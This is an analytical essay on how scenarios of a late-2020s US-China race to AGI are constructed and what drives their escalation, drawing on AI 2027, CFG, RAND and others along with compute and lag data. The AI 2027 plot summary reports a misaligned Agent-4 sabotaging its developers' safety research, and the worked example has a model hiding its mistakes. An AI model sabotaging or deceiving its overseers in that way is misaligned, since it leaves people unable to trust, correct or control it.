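# Scenarios of a US-China race to AGI in the late 2020s: how they are built and what drives their escalation

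## What a race scenario is and where the method comes from

A race scenario is a dated, step-by-step story in which rival states, usually the United States and China, compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any mental task at least as well as a skilled person. The story starts roughly in the present and moves forward by months or years. At each step the writer decides how capable the AI has become, what each government knows about the other, and what each government does next. The best-known example is *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, which follows the race month by month through 2027. Its first author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI.

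People write race scenarios partly because there are no past cases to study, since no country has built AGI. Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios* states that one purpose of scenarios is to serve as artificial case histories where real ones are scarce.

### Forecasts, games, models and fiction

The same Hudson text defines scenarios as attempts to describe "a hypothetical sequence of events" that could plausibly lead to some situation. A scenario follows a single route to an outcome, while a probability forecast, such as a 30% chance of AGI before 2030, covers every route. Each detail added to a scenario makes it less likely. If a story has twenty steps, each with a 90% chance given the ones before it, the whole story has about a 12% chance of coming true.

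In Jasmine Sun's interview *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, Kokotajlo called the probability of *AI 2027* happening literally as written "extremely small", though he expected real events to be broadly similar. The year in the title caused a related confusion. When the scenario was published, Kokotajlo and his co-authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their medians (the dates by which they thought AGI as likely as not) were somewhat later. They added a note saying so in November 2025. It therefore makes more sense to ask which parts of the story would still happen if the details changed than whether the whole story will come true. For example, would China still try to steal the leading American model if every date slipped by three years?

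In a war game, or tabletop exercise, people play governments, companies or AIs and respond to one another, and nobody controls the result. A scenario writer controls every side, which makes the story more orderly but also makes it easy to have the adversary do whatever suits the plot. The *AI 2027* team ran about 25 tabletop exercises for ideas but wrote its story from scratch. Kokotajlo's favourite surprise from the games came when players had their AIs design reliable lie detectors. The American and Chinese leaderships could then check each other's honesty about a treaty, and the American president could check the loyalty of his own officials, which set off a coup and a countercoup. Kokotajlo told Sun that his team had not been thinking about this before.

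A mathematical model starts with a fixed set of players, their options and what each stands to gain, and the modeller derives what follows. *Game Theory* (Kahn and Mann, 1957) describes its subject as the study of conflict situations, including those in which the participants' objectives differ. Anyone who doubts an assumption in a model can change it and see which conclusions no longer hold. A scenario doesn't allow that, but it can include things nobody knows how to put into an equation, like a leaked memo or a president who distrusts flatterers. *AI 2027* combines the two methods. It used quantitative models to estimate when AI would reach certain levels of skill, but its politics are a best guess, made after consulting congressional staffers and people at Washington think tanks. Kokotajlo summarised their replies about who would win the 2028 election as nobody knows. The support for the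 story's precise-looking dates is therefore very uneven.

In answer to the complaint that *AI 2027* is just science fiction, Kokotajlo told Sun that most fiction exists to entertain or to prove a point, whereas he was trying to guess what would actually happen. He had seen both approaches at an early writing workshop, where some participants wrote timelines with dates and others wrote a day in the life of a character in 2035. In *What 2026 looks like* (2021), his first published scenario, he had similarly argued that most stories are "written backwards" from an ending the author already has in mind, while reality runs from past to future.

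This distinction is fair, but readers can't see an author's aims, and a sincere guesser can still drift towards the more gripping turn of events. The blogger Scott Alexander also rewrote *AI 2027* to make it more engaging, though Kokotajlo says the events remained the team's best guess. A firmer difference is that a scenario of this sort contains dates and quantities that can publicly turn out to be wrong. Sun doubts many of the predictions in *AI 2027* but gives it credit for this.

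### Three kinds of scenario

*Scenario types and techniques* (2006), a widely cited guide for futures researchers, sorts scenarios by the question their users want answered: what will happen (usually called predictive scenarios), what can happen (exploratory), or how to reach a chosen target (normative).

*AI 2027* is predictive. Its authors write that "our goal is predictive accuracy" and that they are not recommending the events they describe.

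*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK's Government Office for Science, is an exploratory set of five contrasting futures and gives no likelihood for any of them. For the original 2023 version, the office chose five factors that were both important and uncertain and gave each one two extreme outcomes, which makes 32 combinations. Analysts threw out the incoherent ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The 2026 update uses six factors, including how fast AI improves and how far nations cooperate. Competition between states runs through the set, but only the future called "Take-Off" combines racing with AI that outperforms experts at virtually all mental work. *AI Preparedness*, from the European think tank CFG, also has five futures, including "Diplomacy", "Plateau" and a US-China "Arms Race". The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories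 through 2030* has four.

The main example of the normative kind is *AI 2040* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, and humanity delays superintelligence until 2040. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the story simply assumes the government does what he and his co-authors recommend. They don't expect governments to adopt the policy, but they offer the effects of adopting it as predictions, so the scenario isn't purely normative. They chose the story form to test the policy, arguing that trying to write a detailed, plausible account of a policy succeeding often shows that it is less likely to work than it seemed, or has side effects its supporters never mentioned.

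Readers need to know which kind of scenario they are reading, because each kind fails differently. *AI 2040* never predicted a US-China deal, so if 2029 passes without one, that is little evidence against it. It would be a serious problem for *AI 2040* if the two countries signed the deal and it collapsed in a month. A set of exploratory scenarios fails if none of them prepared anyone for what actually happens. Only a predictive scenario should be judged on whether it gets the overall course of events right.

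### From nuclear war to oil to AI

*Scenario types and techniques* notes that Herman Kahn and his co-author Anthony Wiener, the founders of the scenario method, would have rejected using the word "scenario" for predictions.

In the 1950s, Kahn worked at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US military, where he studied thermonuclear war, a kind of war nobody had fought. Kahn (1960), in *The Nature and Feasibility of War and Deterrence*, assessed what such a war would do to a country, including the genetic damage and the long recovery, and which risks might still lead decision-makers to start one. His book *On Thermonuclear War* made more use of narrative. Farsight's *The Eccentric World of Herman Kahn* describes a series of hypothetical wars that Kahn built, with casualty estimates and accounts of how ordinary survivors would live and rebuild.

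Kahn went on to found the Hudson Institute, whose text on the method defends it mainly because it forces analysts to be specific. Analysts can avoid awkward details if they stay with abstractions, but not if they have to write down what happens next. Writing out the events also leads them to "branching points", where one decision sends events down a different path. The institute answers the objection that only a paranoid mind could invent such crises by saying that planners have to prepare for the crises the real world produces. Another objection is that scenarios may be so unrealistic that they mislead. The institute replies that a scenario "is not used as a predictive device", and that even an unrealistic one can help a discussion by showing that a possibility is unrealistic.

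That second reply is a bit too comfortable, since a story that predicts nothing can never be wrong. Kokotajlo and his co-authors can't use it anyway, because they do aim to predict. The same text contains a warning that applies to them just as much, that scenarios dramatise the possibilities they focus on and "may do little or nothing" for the rest. A vivid story about a race makes racing easy to imagine, but it does nothing to help readers imagine a future in which one side never enters.

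The oil company Shell brought the method into business. Pierre Wack was running planning at Shell's French company when he came across Kahn's work. According to Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, his team's first attempt failed. They took two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would liberalise its oil market, and combined them into four futures. Managers could not use the result because it only restated uncertainties they already knew about.

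Wack then changed two things. He began to look for "predetermined elements", events that have already happened but whose consequences have yet to arrive. For example, when heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, a flood will reach the cities downstream within days. He also asked what each oil-producing country would want. Iran's reserves would soon shrink relative to its output, so it would do better to raise prices than to pump more. Saudi Arabia would earn more than it could usefully spend, which gave it a reason to leave oil in the ground. "If we were Iranian, we would behave the same way", Wack wrote. Writers of race scenarios do the same when they ask how leaders in Beijing would act if they saw China falling behind.

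In September 1972 Wack's team showed Shell's top management a set of scenarios in which oil supplies were disrupted in 1975, when a price agreement with the producers came up for renegotiation. The disruption came in the autumn of 1973. The planners had identified the right pressures but expected the disruption about two years later than it came. Even with the early warning, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on it, by Wack's own estimate. He concluded that a good document was not enough and that planners had to change how managers saw the world. Wack wrote this account after retiring from Shell and had every reason to remember the scenarios fondly, which makes his low estimate of their influence more believable.

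Kokotajlo insisted on detail, as Kahn had, but was willing to predict, which Kahn was not. For *What 2026 looks like* he wrote a history of 2022, then a history of 2023 that assumed the first was true, and continued this way to 2026. He fully expected reality to diverge quickly, and challenged anyone who criticized him for this to produce their own scenario from 2021 that was equally detailed and more accurate. He had meant to continue to AGI but "chickened out", as he put it in an introduction reposted by the forum user Manuel. *AI 2027* is the continuation. By his rough estimate, the first scenario took him two months of half-time work, and the second took five people more than half a year.

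He also claims, much as Kahn did, that writing a scenario teaches the writer something. While working on an earlier, unpublished scenario at OpenAI, he realised that once one company pulls ahead, its rivals gain a reason to call for safety rules, because rules would slow the leader. That idea appears in *AI 2027*, where the trailing American companies demand regulation in July 2027, too late to get it.

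### The technical ideas

Authors set different thresholds for AGI, and a company has reasons to set a low one. In *AI 2027*, the leading company announces AGI five months before the arrival of *superintelligence*, which means AI much better than the best humans at virtually every mental task.

Progress towards either has two main sources. One is *compute*, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Developers measure training compute by the number of arithmetic operations. *AI 2027* puts GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and the first important model in its story at 200 times as many. The other source is *algorithmic progress*, better methods that yield more capable AI from the same compute. *AI 2027* credits each source with about half of recent progress.

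The difference matters in a race because a rival can acquire methods and compute in very different ways. A researcher can pass on a method in conversation. Compute is physical and hard to hide, and governments can restrict it through *chip export controls*, rules that stop companies from selling advanced AI chips to certain countries. The United States imposed these controls on China in late 2022. *Introducing AI 2027* recounts that in 2021 Kokotajlo had guessed they would come in mid-2024. A third asset is the *model weights*, the file of numbers that makes up a trained AI. Anyone who copies the file has the AI without paying to train it, but still needs compute to run it.

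AI can also speed up the search for better algorithms. The *progress multiplier* measures this speedup. At a multiplier of 1.5, a company's algorithmic research advances as far in one week as it would in 1.5 weeks without AI help. A *misaligned* AI is one whose goals differ from those its developers intended.

### The plot of *AI 2027* up to October 2027

OpenBrain stands for whichever American company leads, and DeepCent for its Chinese rival. In late 2025 OpenBrain finishes Agent-1, which excels at AI research, and by early 2026 the company's progress multiplier is 1.5. In mid-2026 DeepCent is about six months behind, and China's leader starts to pool the country's researchers and chips around DeepCent.

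Agent-2 triples the pace of OpenBrain's research in January 2027. In February Chinese spies steal its weights. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage, and both countries reposition military forces around Taiwan, where most American AI chips are made. Agent-3, a superhuman programmer, arrives in March, and by June AI is making OpenBrain's research ten times as fast. OpenBrain announces AGI in July. In August the White House asks the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese data centres, Chinese hawks urge action against Taiwan, and Chinese overtures about arms control fail.

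In September OpenBrain builds Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human and raises the AI research multiplier to 50. Agent-4 is misaligned, and OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that it is sabotaging their work. In October a whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company managers. With DeepCent two months behind, the committee must decide whether to stop using Agent-4 or press on. The scenario has a separate ending for each choice.

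## How the scenario is written, step by step

### Writing forward in time

Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote *AI 2027* in chronological order, so they reached the Oversight Committee's decision only after writing the events before it. They started with the period up to mid-2025, then wrote the next one, and continued until they had an ending. Throughout, they kept asking, in the words of *AI 2027*, "what would happen next". Then they scrapped the draft and did it again.

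In the step set in mid-2026, for example, Chinese intelligence thinks it can steal OpenBrain's model weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. China's leaders can take Agent-1 now, or wait for a better model and risk being locked out. They wait, and in February 2027 they steal Agent-2. To write this step, the team had to decide how well OpenBrain guards its weights, how much a stolen model would help (Agent-1 would speed up Chinese research by nearly 50%) and how patient the leadership would be.

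Besides the 25 or so tabletop exercises, the team drew on comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of specialists in each of AI governance and technical AI work. Such readers can catch a step that looks wrong, but they are less likely to notice an assumption that everyone in the field shares.

The team trusts the part up to the end of 2026 much more than the rest. For those two years, it mostly extended straight-line trends in compute, algorithmic progress and scores on standard tests. From 2027 on, AI in the scenario does enough of the research to change those trends. The team had to guess how much they would speed up, and each guess built on the one before.

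During 2027, the AIs in the story go from mostly doing a research engineer's job to outperforming all humans at everything. That pace is about the team's median guess, but they consider a pace five times slower or faster plausible. The events of that year could therefore take five years or about ten weeks, a 25-fold range. The politics of late 2027 depend on this speed, because a government would have very little time to respond in ten weeks, while China could do a lot about its chip shortage in five years. *A 2032 takeoff story*, a slower scenario on the forum LessWrong, has China start 15 years behind in lithography, the printing of circuits onto silicon, and then advance at twice the historical speed of ASML, the Dutch company that leads the field.

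The team says it wrote the first ending, in which the race continues, without aiming for any particular outcome. It then wrote a second ending from roughly the same premises because it also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome, and that ending went through several versions. Kokotajlo's old complaint about stories "written backwards" applies at least a little to the second ending, so it deserves less weight as a prediction than the first.

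A finished story also doesn't show how sure its writers were of each step, because it is hard to write that the United States nationalises AGI "with 38% probability" and then continue the plot. Readers may also *anchor* on the story, treating a first estimate as the basis for every later one without going back to check it. Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) warns that this is more likely when planners work from a single scenario.

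### Crossing a few uncertainties

An obvious remedy is to write several deliberately different futures. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends this to people working on AI strategy, on the grounds that neither AI expertise nor forecasting methods predict AI reliably. The simplest version combines answers to questions with two possible answers each, as the British government's set did, but uses only two or three questions so that the writer can tell a story for every combination.

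OpenAI used two questions for a set that looks two years ahead, which it published in its newsletter, *The Prompt*. In *AI Global Scenario-Planning*, Sam Brannen of the company's Intelligence and Investigations team names the two drivers as compute capacity and the adoption and spread of AI. DataFunTalk, in *What OpenAI's Analysis Reveals About the US‑China AI Race*, lays out the resulting grid:

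| | US compute falls short | US compute keeps growing |
|---|---|---|
| **US leads in adoption** | The US Standard | America's AI Century |
| **China leads in adoption** | Global AI with Chinese Characteristics | China's AI+ World |

In "China's AI+ World", for example, American data centres keep growing, but China wins customers through lower costs and models adapted to their needs. Brannen also lists signs of which world is arriving: Chinese progress on compute, market share by country, and adoption within the US and China.

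Neither driver measures how capable the AI becomes, so the scenarios describe a contest for customers and would be of little use to a planner worried about a race to AGI. The choice of questions also reflects OpenAI's interests. OpenAI needs data centres and sells AI, and in its best case for America, the country builds the data centres and the world buys the AI. A blogger who reposted the text with a commentary from a Chinese perspective objected that it treats American leadership as the proper default. The blogger gave "China's AI+ World" a 40% chance and "America's AI Century" 25%. These are one person's guesses, and OpenAI's text gives no probabilities.

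*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sullivan and Feldman, 2026), first published in *Foreign Affairs*, deals much more directly with the race. Jake Sullivan was President Biden's national security adviser. He and Feldman ask whether AI will progress to superintelligence or level off for a long time, whether rivals can easily copy a breakthrough, and whether China is really racing for the frontier or plans to imitate later. With two possible answers to each question, there are eight possible worlds, and the essay works out what Washington should do in each.

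If superintelligence is possible, copying is hard and China is racing, the United States might need something like a second Manhattan Project, with export controls as tight as it can enforce. If copying is easy, a single national champion makes little sense, because rivals would soon have whatever it built. The two authors would still have the United States spend heavily on research to stay at the frontier, but match each advance with new defences against AI-enabled attacks. The value of chip controls would depend on why copying is easy. They are nearly useless if China has built its own chip industry, but they still give the United States more time if China is catching up through theft.

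Sullivan and Feldman note that China could take a middle path, and that each question could have a range of answers. A bigger difficulty is that the three questions aren't independent. They say that whether China races depends partly on how fast Beijing thinks AI is advancing and how hard it thinks catching up will be. They also expect that if the United States reached superintelligence while China was holding back, China would probably start racing "overnight", turning one of the eight worlds into another. A grid can't show such changes, which are most of what a race scenario is about, so the eight worlds work better as starting points for scenarios than as scenarios themselves. UDLAP, a Mexican university, summarises the essay's advice as picking a base case and then testing policies against more dangerous alternatives.

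RAND's set of eight AGI futures, one of which is called "Cold War 2", combines a question about causes with a question about outcomes. The first is whether AGI development is centralised or decentralised, and the second is whether the result is good or bad for the United States. This helps planners see how a promising arrangement could turn out badly. But a writer who starts with the outcome has to find events that lead to it, and with enough effort that is nearly always possible, so a story in which centralised development goes badly for America is not evidence that it usually would.

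Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes only two worlds, and in the first the United States has defended its advantage in compute. Anthropic introduces the paper by calling it essential that America and its allies stay ahead of authoritarian governments. The method is close to ordinary advocacy because it presents two worlds and Anthropic states a preference.

The UK's Government Office for Science left any UK government action out of its five futures so that officials could add a policy and see what it changed. The Office reasonably expects the real future to contain elements of each, so there is little point in arguing at length about which of the five the world is in.

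### Combining many variables with expert review

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) began *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, the set of five scenarios that includes "Arms Race", by choosing 25 variables, each of which could alter a major decision about AI if it changed. To get a list of reasonably independent variables, it dropped those that were mainly causes or results of the others, which left nine. These included whether AI at least triples the speed of AI research, whether the American lead over China is narrow, and whether both governments have launched big projects to outpace each other.

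Among the causes it dropped were a Chinese move against Taiwan and the security of AI companies, and among the outcomes was decisive strategic advantage (a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals). These omissions are surprising for anyone interested in a race. Theft and Taiwan drive much of the plot of *AI 2027*. CFG's writers had to add such events back by hand when they wrote the stories, and one of the endings includes an invasion of Taiwan.

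Nine yes-or-no variables give 512 possible worlds. CFG examined pairs and triplets of answers rather than each world individually, and threw out every world containing a combination it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. It then grouped the remaining worlds into about ten stories and drafted them year by year.

The rules for excluding worlds deserve more attention than the stories, because they determine much of what the stories can show. One rule excludes any arms race in which AI has not automated AI research, since CFG doubts that governments would otherwise treat AI as a top security priority. As a result, every arms race in the set comes with fast, AI-driven progress, which a reader could easily mistake for a finding. The rule is also doubtful. Even before AI research is automated, two governments could each put more than $10 billion into a rival project, enough to meet CFG's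 own definition of an arms race, simply because each feared what the other might achieve. CFG also left out worlds in which powerful AI is free to download and nobody misuses it on a large scale, because it thought them less useful to policymakers, not because it thought them unlikely. The number of scenarios that end badly is therefore not evidence that most futures would.

Checking hundreds of combinations also leaves room for mistakes. CFG's list of variables defines a narrow American lead as less than a year over China, but the passage on discarded worlds describes it as at least a year. That passage then rules out combining a narrow American lead with a clear front-runner a year ahead of everyone, unless there is an international agreement. The rule makes sense with the list's definition, as long as the front-runner is American, but with the other definition there is no conflict to rule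 out.

Twenty experts from universities, civil society and government reviewed the drafts of CFG's *The future of AI*. CFG excluded people directly employed in the industry. In the first draft of the race scenario, CFG assumed that an arms race would end in acute conflict, but reviewers argued that the rivals might act with more restraint and settle into a long standoff. CFG kept both possibilities as endings, called "Hot War" and "Multipolar World". All five scenarios now have two endings.

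CFG considered giving likelihoods but decided against it. It chose its other numbers to fit the stories. For example, training compute initially grows 3.25-fold a year in "Arms Race" and 2.5-fold in "Plateau". The early part of *AI 2027* instead bases its plot on numbers worked out first. CFG advises readers to compare trends across its scenarios rather than rely on any single figure.

The two projects are also not fully independent. Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland were among CFG's reviewers, and CFG took early ideas from *What 2026 looks like* and used *AI 2027*'s estimates as an upper limit on compute. Their agreement on a fast, dangerous race is therefore weaker evidence than the same conclusion from two separate teams would be.

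### Writing out a policy's success

*AI 2040* is based on a policy test that the AI Futures Project calls *scenario scrutiny*, which involves writing out in detail how a proposal succeeds. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* lists the problems that tend to come up during the writing.

Some proposals turn out to have very little content. Many American strategies, for instance, amount to beating China to AGI, and the post quotes the writer Gwern, who asks what happens after that. Suppose the United States reaches AGI a year ahead and Beijing declares a national emergency. Does Washington spend the year hacking Chinese AI programmes, sell China a licence, or just enjoy the economic growth until China's AGI arrives? Anyone writing the scenario has to choose, and a strategy of winning the race doesn't specify which option to take.

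Other proposals depend on somebody failing to act in their own interest. The suggested check is to ask at each step whether the world is in *equilibrium*, meaning that every actor is already doing what serves it best, given what the others are doing. Two countries that sign a treaty to stop racing would still have reasons to look for ways around it, so a story in which neither tries needs an explanation. One commenter objected that the test is useless for a leader like Donald Trump, who might change American policy because Xi Jinping insulted him in public. The post allows for actors who misjudge their interests, as long as the writer explains why. That answers the objection in principle, but a writer could use a president's temper to justify almost any turn of events.

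The AI Futures Project found a problem of this kind while working on its next scenario, in which it wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had AI that could outperform the best human programmers. Much of the technology for checking such an agreement did not exist yet, so the project added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it. It also changed its real-world policy priorities.

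The method can also show that a policy doesn't address the main danger. In the autumn of 2027 in *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has to choose between using an AI it can't trust and losing its lead to DeepCent. If Congress had made AI companies strictly liable for the harm they cause, the law would barely affect that choice. A supporter of liability could fairly reply that the law is meant for a different danger, such as criminals misusing AI. The post accepts this, but argues that the two sides would then at least be discussing which future they expect.

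A proposal can pass the test and still be a bad one. The post compares the test to asking a construction firm for blueprints, which is a reasonable condition for bidding but not a reason to award the contract. It also warns that writers can become more confident just because they have been specific, and that a detailed future feels more likely than it is. The person who writes the story usually also decides what counts as plausible, so an optimist can get almost any proposal through. The test is much harder to pass when a critic plays the other side, but the AI Futures Project observes that few people bother, because scrutinising a rival's policy takes a lot of work and does little to help win the argument.

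### A small worked example

The following story uses invented numbers, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. It begins in January 2028 and has two actors, an American AI project and a Chinese one, each working with its government.

The scenario starts with four quantities. The American project has a research level of 6 and the Chinese project a level of 3, where one point is a month's worth of research by people without AI help. Without AI help, the American project would add 3 points a quarter and the Chinese project, which has fewer chips, would add 2.

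Under the updating rule, AI help multiplies this pace by one plus a sixth of the project's level. At level 6, the American project has a multiplier of 2, so it adds 6 points in the first quarter.

The scenario has two decisions. At the end of March, Beijing decides whether to steal the American model, and does so if the American lead has at least doubled. At the end of June, Washington decides whether to stop for three months of safety testing, and does so only if it would still be ahead afterwards.

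From January to March, the American project rises from 6 points to 12 and the Chinese one from 3 to 6. This doubles the American lead from 3 points to 6, so Beijing orders the theft.

*April to June.* The theft succeeds at the start of April and lifts the Chinese project to 12. This assumption is generous to the Chinese project, since a stolen model doesn't come with everything its makers know. Both projects now have a multiplier of 3, but the Americans have more chips, so they reach 21 while the Chinese reach 18. In June, American safety researchers find that their newest model has been hiding its mistakes, and they ask for a pause.

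*July to September.* Officials in Washington refuse the pause because they calculate that China will add 8 points by the end of September and reach 26, which would leave a paused American project 5 points behind. The American project reaches 34.5 with a model that nobody has properly tested. Its lead is now 8.5 points, nearly three times what it was in June, and under Beijing's own rule, China would try to steal again.

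Now change one assumption and let American security hold, so that the theft fails:

| End of | Theft succeeds: US / China | US lead | Theft fails: US / China | US lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 12 / 6 | 6 | 12 / 6 | 6 |
| June | 21 / 18 | 3 | 21 / 10 | 11 |
| September | 34.5 / 26 (no pause) | 8.5 | 21 / 15.3 (pause) | 5.7 |

Washington can now stop for three months and still be ahead, so the safety researchers get the pause they wanted. The officials follow the same rule as before and are no wiser or more cautious. They decide differently in June because security improved in April.

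The calmer version still has to pass the equilibrium test. Beijing has just failed to steal the model and watched the American lead grow from 6 points to 11, and the example gives it no other options. A more careful writer would let it sabotage a data centre or propose a deal, and either move might undo the pause. The pause also depends on Washington knowing how advanced the Chinese project is. If American intelligence put the project at 16 in June when it was at 10, officials would expect it to pass 23 by the end of September and would refuse the pause.

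## The starting position: chips, distance between rivals, and whether both are racing

Changing one assumption changed the outcome of the worked example, and full-length scenarios are just as sensitive to their starting positions. A writer has to decide who holds the world's AI compute, how far the follower trails the leader (the *lag*), how many companies are near the front, how well they guard their model weights, and how much each government knows. Compute limits how many experiments a project can run and how many copies of its AI it can put to work. The lag is roughly how long the leader could pause for safety work without losing its lead.

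In *AI 2027*, China has about 12% of the world's AI compute in mid-2026, and DeepCent is six months behind OpenBrain. By August 2027 China's share has fallen to 10%, against 70% for US companies, but DeepCent's lag has shrunk to two months. Theft and pooling each explain part of the narrowing. Almost half of China's AI compute, or about 6% of the world total, already serves the DeepCent collective in mid-2026, and over 80% of new chips go to a single site, the Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* puts the largest AI companies at 5–10% each in early 2025, so pooling gives China one project about as big as a leading American company was a year earlier. The forecast has the two or three largest at 15–20% each by the end of 2027.

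### Who has the chips

The real Chinese share looks smaller. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips at the end of 2025, and their share had been falling.

Smuggling could change that figure a lot. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025 (one unit is the computing power of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip). The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. If the 5% excludes all of these chips, adding the median would raise it to about 7.5%, and adding the highest estimate would raise it to about 11%. Trade data give some idea of the smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia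 in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

China's estimated share also depends on the unit used. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* gets 11.5% from Epoch's ownership data by counting gigawatts of electricity instead of computing power. This makes China look stronger because its chips use more electricity for the same work. H100-equivalents have a different weakness. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that they compare chips' peak speeds, which a chip never gets near if it spends much of its time waiting for data.

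Chinese companies also rent chips. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on export-controlled American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. American law restricted the sale of chips but not their remote use. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369–22 to restrict remote use too, but by May the Senate had not passed the bill. The Commerce Department has since tightened its rules on renting. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* relays a Reuters report from late November that Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, had delayed releases because it had less access to advanced chips.

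Epoch AI finds that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. *AI 2027*'s figure of 70% for all US companies in August 2027 is therefore probably too low. The US share is similar when counted by location. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025.

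*AI 2027*'s 12% is thus high but not absurd. Its assumption that China would pool its chips has held up less well. Transformer's 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* found no concerted move by the Chinese government to centralise compute. Without that, China's chips remain spread across many competing companies, and no single project gets close to half of them.

### How far behind China is

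On Epoch AI's index of general AI ability, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and the gap has ranged from four to 14 months. *AI 2027*'s prediction of a six-month gap in mid-2026 was a good guess. But estimates published during 2026 run from two or three months, in an April opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, to nine months, in November.

Much of this spread comes from when people measured, because the lag nearly always looks short on the day of a big Chinese release. In July the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had reset the race overnight. Kimi K3 entered one widely used ranking in third place. By mid-September it was ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), because Anthropic,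 OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had all released newer models.

The measured gap between rival models can double depending on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed ones on 17 benchmarks. The open models were 8–10 months behind on tests with private questions but only 4–6 months behind on public ones, which developers can study and train for. Companies also choose which results to publish. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) points out that Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, while an independent index put it behind.

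The gap also varies by skill. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier overall. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found V4 Pro and another Chinese model 4–7 months behind on narrow hacking tasks and further behind on long ones. One possible cause of this variation is *distillation*, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be why Kimi K3 is much worse at exploiting software flaws than its general scores would predict. That result is tentative because CAISI based its estimate of the model's hacking ability on a single benchmark with 41 tasks.

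Some estimates measure the lead in test scores rather than months. In October Bloomberg Intelligence put the American lead at a record low of 3%, because the best DeepSeek model scored 81.1 on the LiveBench test and the best Anthropic model 83.4. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) also notes that only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. A 3% difference can represent a few weeks of work or a year, depending on how hard the last few points are to get. Tom's Hardware reports that by late November the best American model had 65 points and the best Chinese model 47 on a different index, which had just changed its method.

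All these comparisons use models that companies have released. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 for its own research, so outsiders comparing public models could not tell how far ahead it was, and this hidden gap drives the plot. For released models, six to nine months is a reasonable figure for the end of 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds much the same gap for hacking skills in November. *AI 2027* expects a lag of only two months by August 2027, partly because of a stolen model and AI that speeds up research. Among these estimates for 2026, the only one close to that is the two or three months in The Cipher Brief, from an opinion piece that cites no test for its figure.

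### Companies, security and what governments know

*AI 2027* places OpenBrain's American competitors three to nine months behind it, so at least one of them is closer than DeepCent. The real order in late November 2026 was similar, with models from OpenAI, Google and Meta ranking between Anthropic's best and China's best. If the leader stopped for four months, another American company would probably overtake it before a Chinese one did. Scenario writers can easily blame Beijing for haste that domestic competition would cause anyway. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) distinguishes a barely controlled race among a handful of companies from the race between the superpowers.

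*AI 2027* rates security on a scale from RAND. In early 2026 OpenBrain is at level 2, where it can stop only low-priority attacks by capable hacking groups. By the middle of the year it reaches level 3, which is meant to stop insiders and top criminal gangs, but levels 4 and 5, which are meant to stop attacks by states, are still far off. A scenario written today would also need an assumption about distillation, which requires no break-in. Anthropic describes thousands of fraudulent accounts collecting its models' answers. In September 2026 the FBI, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models in this way.

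In the story, a few dozen American officials know what Agent-2 can do, and so do the Chinese spies inside OpenBrain. OpenBrain briefs the government to stay on good terms with the one institution that could stop it. Real officials may find out what a model can do more haphazardly. In June 2026, three days after the release of Claude Fable 5, then the most powerful public model, the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to it, and Anthropic took it offline. ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* traces the restriction to worries about a way around the model's safeguards and a phone call from Amazon's chief executive. The restriction applied to a finished model, so "export controls" in a scenario can mean limits on models as well as chips.

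### Whether China is racing to AGI

In *AI 2027*, China starts racing only in mid-2026, when its General Secretary, who prefers manufacturing and distrusts software companies, commits to a big AI push. *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026), a study by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, interprets China's approach through four lenses and concludes that it is a messy, still-developing mix of all four. It finds that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of AI priorities but isn't the guiding aim that it is in Silicon Valley, and might never be. This finding is more credible because a China in full pursuit of AGI would have made a neater story for a study about a world in which AGI is imminent.

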